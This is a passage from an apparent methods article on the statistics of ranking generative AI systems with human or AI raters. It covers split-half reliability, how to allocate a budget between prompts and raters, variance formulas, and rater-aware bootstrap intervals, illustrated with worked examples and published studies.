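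The variance formulas give a rough estimate of how closely a new set of 50 prompts would match the existing leaderboard. The difference between two independent studies of 50 prompts has a variance of σ²(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.04σ². The difference between a subset of m original prompts and the full set has the same variance when 1/m − 1/50 is 0.04, which makes m about 17. A new study should therefore match the leaderboard about as well as 17 of the original prompts do. Interpolating between the rows for 10 and 20 prompts gives a mean rho of roughly 0.92, with perfect order in about a quarter of repeats.

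This estimate treats the ratings as simple averages and the observed gaps between systems as the true ones. It is probably a little optimistic, because noise tends to make those gaps look wider than they are. In any study where the formulas roughly hold, one can predict how well a full repeat would agree with the original from the correlation between the full leaderboard and subsets one-third its size.

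### Separate halves and repeated studies

Researchers can avoid the overlap by splitting the data in half, ranking the systems in each half and comparing the two rankings. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used a similar method with survey respondents, splitting them at random 1,000 times and correlating the two halves' results across questions.

Each half has only half the data, so the correlation understates how reliable the full sample is. The usual adjustment is the Spearman–Brown correction, which turns a correlation r between halves into

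2r / (1 + r)

When the researchers in the survey study ranked questions by their average answer, the halves correlated at 0.98, or 0.99 after correction. For one measure involving respondents' ideology, the correlation was only 0.35, or 0.52 after correction. The correction formula is only approximate for rank correlations, and with very few systems it can give values that no pair of rankings could produce.

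Search researchers have long compared results on separate sets of topics. According to *A few good topics*, Zobel found in 1998 that results on 25 topics predicted the relative performance of systems on a different 25 reasonably well. In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) then estimated how often a different set of the same size would lead to a different conclusion about two systems. The error rates were larger than they expected. They could calculate these rates directly only for sets of up to 25 topics and had to extrapolate for larger sets. This limit is the main drawback of splitting the data, since two equal sets can each contain at most half of it.

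If researchers divide the raters into halves but both halves judge the same prompts, the test can't detect an unlucky choice of prompts. Dividing the prompts but keeping the same raters would likewise miss an unlucky choice of raters. A stricter test would give each half its own raters and prompts, but this discards the judgments that pair one half's raters with the other half's prompts.

Two separate halves of one study share the same instructions and usually the same outputs from each system, so repeating the study can reveal variation that comparing the halves misses. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), researchers ranked fifteen language models with nine methods of measuring persuasion. For the eight they considered reliable, correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 between halves and from 0.64 to 0.99 between runs. The lower minimum between runs suggests that, for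 at least some methods, splitting one run overstated the ranking's stability.

Repeating a study is the most direct test of rank stability but also the most expensive, since it costs as much as the original. Camp and colleagues' 113 repeated listening tests are unusual for that reason. A smaller repeat can still be informative. Inbasekar and colleagues generated new videos for 20 of their prompts, using the original short wording instead of the expanded version, and had the AI judge score them with new questions. The six models ranked in the same order as on the expanded versions of those prompts. This is better evidence of stability than the 100% in their subset test, although the prompts still covered the same 20 ideas.

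### Perfect order, the top system and individual pairs

The share of draws that reproduce the full leaderboard's exact order is easier to interpret than a correlation, but one near-tie can keep it low however well the study ranks everything else. If small samples order Eleven Labs and Sonic at random, no more than about half the draws can match the full order. Translation researchers use a related measure, the stable ranking probability, to compare study designs.

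Reporting each system separately shows which ranks are unstable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) drew 10,000 bootstrap samples of prompts and counted how often each of eight models kept its listed rank. The researchers scored every model on the same sample each time, so a hard set of prompts affected all of them. The full ranking did not stay the same across the samples. One model had results for only three prompts, so the researchers had to discard 417 samples that contained none of the three.

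Someone who only needs the best system can measure how often the samples agree on first place. Finding the best system usually takes less data than ranking them all, because it is often far ahead of most of the others. In a comparison of 32 similar-sized language models, Yauney and colleagues found that 25 test questions could reliably order only models at least 5 percentage points apart. The top model differed by more than that in two-thirds of its comparisons with other models, but a model in the middle did in only one-third.

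The Indian speech results show a similar pattern across languages, which serve as separate samples because each has its own sentences. Gemini came first in nine of the ten languages and was almost level with Eleven Labs in Marathi. The order of Eleven Labs, Sonic and Bulbul varied. Some of that variation may be real, since a system can be better in one language than another, but first place was still much more secure than the next three. A large lead over most systems does not secure first place if the top two are close, as in *WORLDJEN*, where the AI judge's ratings for Veo and Kling were only 24 points apart.

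To measure agreement, Yauney and colleagues propose grouping pairs of models by the gap between their scores on the full benchmark, then finding the smallest gap at which a small set of questions orders the pairs correctly at least 80% of the time. A single correlation can hide this gap. With ten questions chosen by the same method, tau was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, but the smallest reliable gap was 6 percentage points on both. The models' scores ranged from 25 to 75 on BIG-Bench Hard and from 21 to 45 on GPQA, so the lower correlation on GPQA probably reflects how close together the scores were rather than a worse set of questions.

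Their comparisons involved hundreds of models. Seven speech systems form only 21 pairs, too few to group by the size of the gap between them. With so few systems, researchers can report how often each neighbouring pair keeps its order in separate samples. The whole ranking should be less stable than any one pair. If each of the six neighbouring pairs keeps its order in 95% of samples, and the errors are independent, all six keep their order in about 74% of samples.

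## Splitting a budget between raters and prompts

Two systems can swap ranks when a study is repeated because the new prompts suit one of them better or because the new raters have different tastes. Collecting more judgments on the same 50 prompts gives a more precise estimate of which system people prefer on those prompts, but the answer could still be different on another 50. A budget therefore has to cover enough prompts and raters as well as enough judgments, and the best split depends on how much prompts and raters vary and what each costs.

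### Two samples in one study

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone ranked generative systems. In an experiment on memory for words, researchers test a sample of people on a sample of words and want conclusions that hold for other people and other words. Many of them treated only the people as a sample. According to Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), Coleman objected to this in 1964 and Herbert Clark argued the point more fully in 1973. Baayen and colleagues add that there are so many possible words and sentences that any set of language materials has to be a sample.

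*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) explains that researchers who average over stimuli such as words, and check only whether an effect holds across people, find "significant" effects far too often. Those effects may vanish with new words. The same three psychologists had shown in 2014 that recruiting more people can't fully solve this problem. When everyone responds to the same stimuli, adding people raises the chance of detecting a real difference only toward a ceiling below 100%, which is set by the sample of stimuli and can be low.

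Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, turns this idea into a planning method. Researchers use a pilot study to estimate a variance component for each source of variation, such as prompts or raters. They then divide each component by the number of prompts or raters in a proposed design to predict its precision before paying for it.

Recent applications mostly use AI models as raters, but they show how much the best split can vary. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that safety ratings depended heavily on which AI model gave them. Dropping some test items to pay for more AI raters lowered the standard error by 9% at the same cost. On a multiple-choice test with an answer key, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so it was better to buy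 more questions. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, found that having an AI rater repeat a task with the same instructions added little reliability, because the scores barely changed. Changing the model or the instructions added much more.

### The variance of a preference rate

For two systems, A and B, count a judgment as 1 if the rater prefers A and 0 if the rater prefers B. The judgment y of rater r on prompt p is then

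y = μ + aₚ + bᵣ + eₚᵣ

Here μ is the true preference rate, averaged over all the prompts and raters the study should represent. The term aₚ is how much more often raters prefer A on prompt p than on the average prompt, and bᵣ is how much more often rater r prefers A than the average rater does. Everything else goes into eₚᵣ, including chance and a rater's unusual reaction to a particular prompt. All three terms average zero and are assumed to be uncorrelated.

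Suppose a study spreads n judgments evenly over P prompts and R raters. Each prompt receives n/P judgments, so its aₚ enters the total n/P times. Dividing the total by n leaves each prompt with a weight of 1/P. By the same reasoning, each rater has a weight of 1/R and each judgment a weight of 1/n:

estimate − μ = (1/P) Σ aₚ + (1/R) Σ bᵣ + (1/n) Σ eₚᵣ

The average of P independent terms has a variance of one term's variance divided by P. The variance of the estimated preference rate is therefore

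σ²ₚ/P + σ²ᵣ/R + σ²ₑ/n

where σ²ₚ is the prompt variance, σ²ᵣ the rater variance and σ²ₑ the residual variance. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error.

In an invented example, the prompt variance is 0.05, the rater variance is 0.01 and the remaining component is 0.19. They add up to 0.25, the variance of a single vote when people choose each system half the time. The prompt variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.22, so A might get 72% of the votes on one prompt and 28% on another. The standard deviation for raters is only 0.10, so one rater might choose A 60% of the time and another 40%.

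If 20 raters each judge the same 50 prompts, the variance is 0.05/50 + 0.01/20 + 0.19/1,000 = 0.00169, which gives a standard error of 0.041. The table compares this with three other ways to collect 1,000 judgments. Its last column gives the number of independent votes that would give the same standard error.

| Prompts | Raters | Judgments per prompt | Judgments per rater | Standard error | Equivalent independent votes |
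|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 0.041 | 148 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 0.035 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 50 | 0.027 | 338 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.016 | 1,000 |

All four studies have 1,000 judgments, but the 95% interval would be about ±8 percentage points in the first and ±3 in the last. If people really prefer A 55% of the time, the first study will usually fail to show that A is ahead.

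More raters can't make up for too few prompts. With 50 prompts, the first term stays at 0.001 however many people vote, so the standard error never falls below about 0.032. A million votes on those prompts would give no more precision than 250 independent votes. Likewise, with 20 raters, the standard error can't fall below about 0.022, however many prompts they judge.

These figures assume that all raters cast the same number of votes. Otherwise, 1/R becomes the sum of the squares of each rater's share of the votes, which is larger. By this measure, the seven raters in *WORLDJEN* count as only about four, because three of them cast most of the votes.

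The formula also covers only one pair of systems. Seven systems form 21 pairs, so a study needs 21,000 judgments to have 1,000 for each pair. A Bradley–Terry fit can require fewer because it also uses indirect comparisons, but these share many of the same errors if they come from the same few raters or prompts.

### Estimates from human studies

Prompts vary more than raters in the invented components, but raters varied more than prompts in at least one pairwise study. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven English and psychology undergraduates compared short stories by different language models. Each of the three match-ups between models had 20 pairs of stories, based on the same 20 premises. For every pair, the students said which story was better overall and on five qualities, such as empathy.

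The researchers estimated how much votes varied between readers and between story pairs for each of the six questions in each match-up. The variance between readers was larger in 12 of the 18 cases. On the log-odds scale, the median variance was 0.38 for readers and 0.28 for story pairs. Near a preference rate of 50%, a small change in log-odds changes the probability by a quarter as much, so we divide the variances by 16 to convert them to the probability scale. That gives about 0.024 for readers and 0.018 for story pairs, and leaves about 0.209 for the residual.

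With these values, the formula predicts a standard error of 0.076 for the 140 votes in one match-up, or a 95% interval of about ±15 points. The published intervals for overall preference are slightly wider, at about ±15 to ±18 points. The next table shows what other designs would have achieved with the same number of votes.

| Premises | Readers | Standard error with 140 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 0.076 |
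| 140 | 7 | 0.071 |
| 20 | 140 | 0.050 |
| 140 | 140 | 0.042 |

Using seven times as many premises would have reduced the error only a little, while using 140 readers instead of seven would have cut it by a third. Readers in the study preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o in 60% to 63% of votes. That preference looks almost certain if only the story pairs are treated as a sample, but it isn't statistically significant if the readers are treated as a sample too.

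The estimates are rough because seven people are too few to measure how much readers in general vary. The estimated variance between story pairs was exactly zero in six of the 18 cases, more likely because the data were limited than because the premises make no difference. Each model wrote only one story per premise, so the story-pair variance also includes some chance variation in what the models generated.

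Other studies confirm that individual raters can have stable tastes that don't average out when each rater makes many judgments. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 15 art experts made an average of 3,060 comparisons each, but the correlation between one expert's ranking of the paintings and the group's still ranged from 0.78 to 0.92.

The most extreme case involves ratings rather than comparisons. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) asked three fluent Bangla speakers to rate how well emojis from eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. All three rated every model on every sentence, giving 6,960 ratings. One rater was far more generous than the others, but this didn't affect the ranking because it raised every model's score. The ranking was affected by differences in taste, as one rater strongly favoured longer strings of emojis while another showed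 no clear preference for length. Leaving out one rater changed the winner in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku could finish anywhere from first to last.

Sadab and Sakhawat found that 19 of the 28 differences between models were significant when they averaged the three raters and treated only the sentences as a sample, but none were when they treated the raters as a sample too. Their reliability coefficient, which is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that reflects real differences between the models, was 0.34. They estimate that reaching the usual target of 0.8 would take 27 raters, and that with only three raters no number of sentences would be enough.

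Even 27 may be too few. The models' average scores differed by less than rater disagreement alone would be expected to produce, so a standard estimate of the real variance between the models would be zero. Sadab and Sakhawat appear to have used a method that gives a higher estimate.

Anand and colleagues found that about 1,000 sentences were enough for a stable ranking with 200 raters. Suppose speech raters vary as much as the story readers, with a variance of 0.024, and sentences have the variance of 0.05 from the invented example. Raters and sentences together then produce a standard error of about 0.013. Apart from Eleven Labs and Sonic, neighbouring systems on the full leaderboard are at least 28 points apart, which means people prefer the better one at least 54% of the time. That is at least 0.04 above an even split, or about three times the standard error, so the choice of raters and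 sentences shouldn't often reverse the order of those pairs.

In a single language, the same study would have only about 20 raters and 100 sentences. The standard error from raters and sentences would then rise to 0.041, as large as the margin. Both standard errors are minimums because they leave out the residual term. They also use assumed variances from outside the speech study, which researchers could replace with estimates from the released speech data.

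### The costs of raters and prompts

Recruiting raters and creating prompts both have fixed costs. Without those costs, the best design would always use a new rater and a new prompt for every judgment. The story researchers chose their seven readers from 70 applicants, trained them online and paid each $100 for 60 pairs of stories. They say their budget determined the number of readers. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes. Anand and colleagues screened and trained their listeners, which is hard to justify for someone who will make only one comparison.

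A prompt costs more when there are more systems, because each system has to produce an output for it. A new sentence in a seven-system speech study can require seven recordings, and Anand and colleagues also needed a language expert to check the sentence. Generating the outputs for a new prompt may cost a fraction of a cent in a chatbot study, but for video it can cost more than a vote.

The variance formula can take these costs into account. At the best split, an extra dollar lowers the variance by the same amount whether it goes to prompts, raters or judgments. Working this out gives

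judgments per prompt = √( σ²ₑ/σ²ₚ × cost of a prompt / cost of a judgment )

judgments per rater = √( σ²ₑ/σ²ᵣ × cost of a rater / cost of a judgment )

If either result is below 1, the answer is one.

Suppose a judgment costs $0.50, a prompt $2 and a rater $20 to recruit and train. With the components from the first example, each prompt should get √(3.8 × 4) = 3.9 judgments and each rater should make √(19 × 40) = 27.6. A budget of $1,000 then buys about 575 judgments from 21 raters on 147 prompts, with a standard error of 0.034. With only one judgment per prompt, the lowest standard error for the same $1,000 would be 0.039, because too much of the budget would go to prompts.

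One judgment per prompt is best only if a prompt costs less than about a quarter as much as a judgment, because σ²ₚ/σ²ₑ is 0.26 in this example. A cost ratio that low is realistic for text but less so for video. Costs also affect how close a study should come to using a different rater for every vote. Experts who need an hour of training should each cast more votes than volunteers who can start immediately.

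### One rating or two for each translation

The strongest experimental evidence for collecting a single rating comes from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German systems and 13 English–Chinese systems. All the systems translated the same 181 documents, though the researchers shortened some of them for English–German. Three translators from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese rated each output, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages.

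Because each output had three ratings, Riley and colleagues could simulate smaller studies by using only some of them. They then measured how often one simulated study supported the conclusions of another. Their measure, the stable ranking probability, works as follows:

1. Take two studies with the same design and list every pair of systems for which the first study found a statistically significant difference.
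2. Check whether the second study puts the systems in each of those pairs in the same order. Its differences need not be significant.
3. Count the comparison as a success only if every pair on the list passes.
4. Repeat for all ordered pairs of simulated studies, and report the share of successes.

A single reversal counts as a failure, but reversing two nearly tied systems doesn't if the first study didn't claim a difference between them. This makes the measure more useful than requiring the whole ranking to match exactly. Riley and colleagues also preferred it to average correlations, which pairs of very different systems tended to dominate. However, a study too small to find any significant differences automatically succeeds, so researchers should report the measure together with the number of significant differences. About a dozen other measures led to the same answers to the questions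 that Riley and colleagues studied.

With a fixed number of ratings, rating n documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice. The variance formula predicts this. Doubling the ratings per prompt halves the number of prompts, which doubles the prompt term. The residual term depends on the total number of ratings, so it stays the same. The rater term also stays the same if the same people share the work. Under this model, if adding a prompt uses no budget beyond its ratings, a second rating of the same output never improves stability more than a first rating of a new one.

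Riley and colleagues found a much larger benefit from having the same person rate all the systems' translations of a document. This roughly doubled the stable ranking probability for English–German compared with assigning translations freely. If different people rate different systems, a system can gain several places because its raters were lenient. Pairwise comparisons avoid much of this problem because one person judges both outputs.

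Dividing the work equally between raters gave more stable rankings for German, but giving most of it to a few raters was better for Chinese. The Chinese raters agreed less than the German raters about individual documents (average Kendall's tau of 0.29 versus 0.40) but more about the overall ranking (0.85 versus 0.69). It therefore mattered little which Chinese rater did most of the work, as long as that person rated many documents. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, together with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement. The Chinese result is weak evidence for unequal shares because it comes from six raters who each saw only half the documents.

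The study used only experienced, expert translators and at most three ratings per output, which limits how far its results apply. Riley and colleagues warn that their recommendations may not suit non-experts or very different rating methods.

### Ten or more ratings per item

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) seems to recommend the opposite. It studies how to split a budget between the number of items and the number of ratings per item, and reports that the smallest sufficient budget almost always involved more than ten ratings per item. For every dataset, a budget of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough on at least one metric. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), which summarizes these results for a wider audience, says that the usual three to five raters per item are often not enough.

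These results come from simulations. Pandita and colleagues fitted a statistical model to datasets in which people had labelled, for example, social media comments as toxic or chatbot conversations as safe. They used it to simulate human answers for any number of items and ratings. They also generated answers from two imaginary AI models. Model A answered exactly as the human population would, and Model B did the same but with random noise added. They then looked for the smallest budget that would show A to be significantly better.

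The answer depended on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy compares a model's most common answer with the human raters' majority vote, while total variation compares the full distributions of answers. If 70% of people call a comment toxic and a model does so 50% of the time, the distributions differ by 0.2 for "toxic" and 0.2 for "not toxic", or 0.4 in total. The table shows the smallest sufficient budget when noise made up 30% of model B's answer distribution, and the best number of ratings per item at that budget.

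| Dataset | Possible answers | Budget and ratings per item for accuracy | Budget and ratings per item for total variation | Items left for total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 2,500, with 1 each | 1,000, with 120 each | about 8 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 3 | 1,000, with 1 each | 500, with 80 each | about 6 |
| D3code (offensiveness) | 2 | 2,500, with 2 each | 1,000, with 140 each | about 7 |
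| Jobs, question 1 | 5 | 250, with 1 each | 250, with 40 each | about 6 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 12 | 500, with 100 each | 250, with 240 each | about 1 |

For accuracy, one or two ratings per item were best in four of the five datasets. The fifth had 12 possible answers, so a few votes would often fail to reveal the most popular one. A pairwise vote usually has only two to four possible answers, so it more closely resembles the other four datasets.

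For total variation, many ratings per item were best because three people can't show that opinion is split 70 to 30. Their votes can only split 3–0, 2–1, 1–2 or 0–3. But the last column shows that these designs would include very few items, and eight comments, let alone one, are too few for comparing two real systems.

Such small sets work in the simulation because model A matches human opinion better on every item, apart from chance. Real systems have different strengths, so one can win on news and lose on poetry. The simulation largely leaves out this kind of prompt variance, which makes a small set of prompts unreliable. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried other kinds of noise or tested their results on newly collected data. Even within the simulation, the advice for total variation depended on the goal. At the same budgets, one to eight ratings per item gave the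 narrowest confidence intervals on these five datasets.

An earlier study by the same group, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), found that the best split depends on how models are scored. It used simulated numerical ratings, such as toxicity on a scale of 1 to 5. When each model was scored by how far its average answer was from the average human rating, it was better to collect more ratings per item, up to about 100. When each model was scored by the number of items on which it came closer than the other model, it was better to collect more items. A small change in an item's average rating always changes the distance, but it rarely changes which model is closer.

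Homan and colleagues also needed far larger budgets, at least partly because they studied models that were more alike. For the distance measure, 1,000 items required at least 25 ratings each, or 25,000 in total. The later study's budget of 1,000 applies to a large artificial difference, so researchers shouldn't expect it to be enough for two similar systems.

### Many ratings and many raters

Different goals explain most of the apparent conflict. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by average quality, as a pairwise leaderboard does. Each rating is only a small part of that average, and a rating of a new prompt contributes more than another rating of an old one. The closest equivalents in the simulations, counting wins and comparing majority votes, also favoured more items with few ratings each in most cases.

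An evaluation needs many ratings per item when each item's result matters by itself. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of an estimated preference rate for one fixed prompt as p(1 − p)/m, where p is the true rate among all raters and m is the number of raters. If opinion is evenly split, the standard error is 0.29 with three raters, 0.11 with 20 and 0.05 with 100. Finding out which prompts divide people, or whether an AI model can predict those divisions, takes dozens of votes on each prompt. Riley and colleagues mention an earlier translation study that recommended at least 15 ratings per item to get accurate scores for individual translations.

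Neither side of the debate shows how many different people a study needs. Riley and colleagues had only six or seven translators for each language pair. Homan and colleagues ignored who gave each rating and treated all ratings as independent, which they say is reasonable if each person rates at most one item. In a study where 20 people rate everything, that assumption removes the rater term from the formula and makes the results look more certain than they are.

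The phrase "raters per item" makes this easy to miss. Korn and Welty compare two ways to judge a restaurant. In the broad approach, 1,000 people each try one meal, and in the deep approach, 20 people each try the same 50 meals. The deep approach has 20 raters per item but only 20 raters altogether. If the 1,000 people all try different meals, the broad approach is the last design in the table of 1,000 judgments, with a standard error of 0.016, and the deep approach is the first, with a standard error of 0.041. The deep approach would reveal more about each dish, but it would be much worse for deciding which of two restaurants is better overall.

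With those same components, the number of raters matters far more than whether each prompt gets one rating or two. If 20 raters make 1,000 judgments, switching from two ratings on each of 500 prompts to one on each of 1,000 lowers the standard error only from 0.028 to 0.027. Dividing the same 1,000 prompts among 100 raters instead of 20 lowers it further, to 0.018.

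## What a bootstrap interval measures

The same votes can give a 95% bootstrap interval of ±3 percentage points or ±9, depending on what the analyst resamples. A bootstrap imitates repeating a study, so the analyst must decide which parts of the study would change in a repeat. Resampling single votes ignores the fact that many votes share a rater or a prompt, although differences among raters and prompts can cause most of the error.

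### Four ways to resample

Suppose each row of a data file holds one vote, with the rater, the prompt, the two systems and the winner. An analyst can build a new file from it in four ways:

1. Resample votes. Draw single rows at random, with replacement, until the new file is as long as the old one.
2. Resample prompts. Draw as many prompts as the study had, with replacement. Each time a prompt comes up, copy all the votes on it.
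3. Resample raters. Draw as many raters as the study had, with replacement. Each time a rater comes up, copy all of that rater's votes.
4. Resample both. Draw a list of raters and, separately, a list of prompts. If a rater comes up twice and a prompt three times, copy that rater's vote on that prompt six times. Drop every vote whose rater or prompt did not come up.

All the procedures then refit the Bradley–Terry model, repeat the process many times and take percentiles. Owen analysed the fourth procedure in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) and named it after a sampling model from 1956. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) recommends this procedure for experiments in which many people respond to the same words.

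The table shows the results of applying all four to the invented study in which 20 raters each judge the same 50 prompts. The variance components are 0.05 for prompts, 0.01 for raters and 0.19 for the residual. The true standard error is therefore 0.041, which gives a 95% interval of about ±8 points.

| Resampled | What changes in the imagined repeat | Variance included | Standard error | 95% interval |
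|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Every vote has its own new rater and prompt | (σ²ₚ + σ²ᵣ + σ²ₑ)/n | 0.016 | ±3 points |
| Prompts | New prompts, same raters | σ²ₚ/P + σ²ₑ/n | 0.034 | ±7 points |
| Raters | New raters, same prompts | σ²ᵣ/R + σ²ₑ/n | 0.026 | ±5 points |
| Both | New raters and new prompts | σ²ₚ/P + σ²ᵣ/R + 3σ²ₑ/n | 0.045 | ±9 points |

The vote bootstrap gives the standard error of a study with 1,000 raters and 1,000 prompts, but this study has only 20 raters and 50 prompts. Resampling only raters makes sense if those 50 prompts are the only ones that matter, such as the fixed announcements of a railway station, and resampling only prompts makes sense if the same 20 people will judge every future system. To predict what a new study with new raters and prompts would find, the analyst has to resample both.

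Many published intervals account for less uncertainty than readers may assume. Seven people cast all the human votes in *WORLDJEN*, but Inbasekar and colleagues resampled the votes individually. Other researchers resample prompts and state the limits of doing so. *Video2World* (2026), a test of coding agents that turn videos into interactive worlds, collected 243 valid judgments from three raters. It resampled the source videos, each with all its votes, and notes that the intervals apply only to this group of raters. The three agreed on which system was better, or that neither was, in only 31 of 81 comparisons, so three other people might well have produced different scores. *DiRAFT* (2026), which compares synthetic financial transcripts, notes a similar limit for its two annotators.

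Resampling prompts instead of single comparisons sometimes changes little. In *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), four language models proposed research ideas from 200 small sets of papers. An AI judge compared every pair of proposals for each set, giving 1,200 comparisons. Resampling the 200 sets made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling the 1,200 comparisons, but all 10,000 resamples gave the same ranking.

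Resampling raters had a larger effect in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, in which seven students judged short stories. The paper reports 18 preference rates, one for each combination of match-up and question. Ten of the 18 intervals excluded an even split when the researchers resampled story pairs, but only five did when they resampled raters. A statistical model that allowed for variation in both also produced five such intervals.

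### Errors of the two-way bootstrap

The last interval in the table is slightly too wide. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling method gets the variance exactly right when raters and prompts are crossed. Owen found that the pigeonhole bootstrap overestimates the variance, mainly because it counts the residual variance three times.

The factor of three arises because a vote's number of copies is the product of two random counts, the number of times its rater is drawn and the number of times its prompt is drawn. Each count has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1, so its average square is about 2. The product has a mean of 1 and an average square of about 2 × 2 = 4, so its variance is about 3, compared with 1 in the vote bootstrap.

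The extra residual variance in the pigeonhole bootstrap widens the interval only slightly when raters and prompts cause most of the error. The effect is largest when every vote has its own rater and its own prompt. The pigeonhole interval is then about 1.7 times as wide as it should be, and the vote bootstrap is the right choice.

Wrongly using the vote bootstrap can do far more damage. In Owen's example, 480,189 Netflix customers gave 100 million ratings to 17,770 films. Resampling individual ratings would understate the films' contribution to the variance of the average rating by a factor of about 56,200, and the customers' contribution by a factor of about 646. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, argue that overstating the variance by at most a factor of three is much more acceptable.

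Owen and Eckles also replaced the draws with random weights. Each rater and each prompt gets an independent weight with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, for example 0 or 2 with equal probability. A vote's weight is its rater's weight times its prompt's weight. This is easier to compute for very large datasets, and it extends to a third source of variation, such as the voice a speech system uses.

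These results concern averages, but a leaderboard needs intervals for Bradley–Terry scores. Owen expected the pigeonhole bootstrap to also work for any estimate that solves equations built from averages. A Bradley–Terry fit is one such estimate, because it matches each system's predicted wins to its actual wins. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) later proved that the bootstrap is valid in large samples for a broad class of these estimates.

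### When one rater casts many of the votes

In this invented example, seven raters have cast 100 votes on systems A and B.

| Rater | Votes | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 32 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 62 |

Resampling votes gives a 95% interval of 52% to 71% for A's share, which puts A ahead, but resampling raters gives 46% to 73%, which includes 50%. The first rater is missing from about a third of the rater resamples, and A's share then falls to around 50%. The first rater appears at least twice in about a quarter of the rater resamples, and A's share is then usually 68% or more.

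Suppose instead that four people had cast those 40 votes, each choosing A eight times out of ten. The total would still be 62 to 38, but resampling the ten raters would give an interval of 52% to 72%, almost the same as resampling votes. The interval in the original example is wider because 40 of the votes reflect one person's taste.

Seven raters are also too few to estimate an interval precisely. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, resample participants by default. In their simulations, the intervals had the right width on average, but with few participants a single interval could be much too wide or too narrow.

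Survey statisticians summarize this problem with the design effect, the ratio of an estimate's real variance to the variance it would have if all the votes were independent. Suppose a rater casts m votes, each with variance σ², and any two of them have the same correlation. The variance of their average contains m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of σ² × correlation, all divided by m². That simplifies to

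variance of the average = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1) × correlation]

so that

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

An interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect. If raters cast different numbers of votes, m is the sum of the squares of those numbers divided by the total number of votes. One of the seven raters cast 40 votes and the other six cast 10 each, so m is (40² + 6 × 10²)/100 = 22, although the average is about 14 votes per rater. In the Netflix data, the average film had about 5,650 ratings, but m for films was 56,200 because a few popular films had so many ratings.

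The formula helps explain the results for short stories. The researchers put the correlation between two readers' votes on the same story pair at 0.030. With seven votes per pair, the design effect is 1 + 6 × 0.030 = 1.18, which would widen an interval by only 9%. The typical variance between readers is about 0.024 out of 0.25 on the probability scale, which implies a correlation of about 0.1 between votes by the same reader. Each reader cast 20 votes in a match-up, so the design effect is about 2.8 and the interval should be nearly 1.7 times as wide.

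Even a tiny correlation matters in large groups. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the formula to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 860 per subject. At that size, a correlation of 0.001 between questions on the same subject gives a design effect of 1.86. Accounting for correlation within subjects made neighbouring models in the top ten harder to separate, mainly because of three pairs between fourth and seventh place.

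Anand and colleagues say only that they resampled "the preference data", which could mean single comparisons, sentences or raters. The width of their intervals suggests single comparisons. If votes were independent, Gemini's 46,023 comparisons should give its score a margin of about ±3 points, which is the published figure. Resampling raters would give a similar margin only if one rater's votes were hardly more alike than votes from different people.

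### Tracking raters across items

The advice in *Forest vs Tree* to collect more than ten ratings per item came from simulations that treated every rating as independent. In a follow-up, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested what happens when the simulation keeps track of who gave each rating. They used three datasets:

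- DICES: 350 chatbot conversations, which all 123 raters judged for safety.
- Toxicity: 107,620 social media comments in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch. There were 17,280 raters in all.
- D3code: 4,554 items that 4,309 raters from 21 countries judged for offensiveness.

Three ways of resampling have been compared. The first, the two-way bootstrap, draws items and raters separately and uses the same raters for every item, so a strict rater remains strict across items. The second draws items and then draws new raters for each item, so it doesn't preserve a rater's tendencies from one item to the next. The third, for batched data, draws batches, then items within each batch, then raters from the people who rated that batch.

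They reused the simulated models A and B from their earlier work, with some of B's answers randomized. To get a p-value, they compared the simulated gap between A and B with gaps from simulations that mixed the two models' answers at random.

On DICES, with 30% of B's answers randomized and a budget of 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 with rater tracking and 0.019 without it, both below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 20% randomized, 25,000 ratings were enough for a significant result on accuracy without tracking, but no budget up to 50,000 was enough with it.

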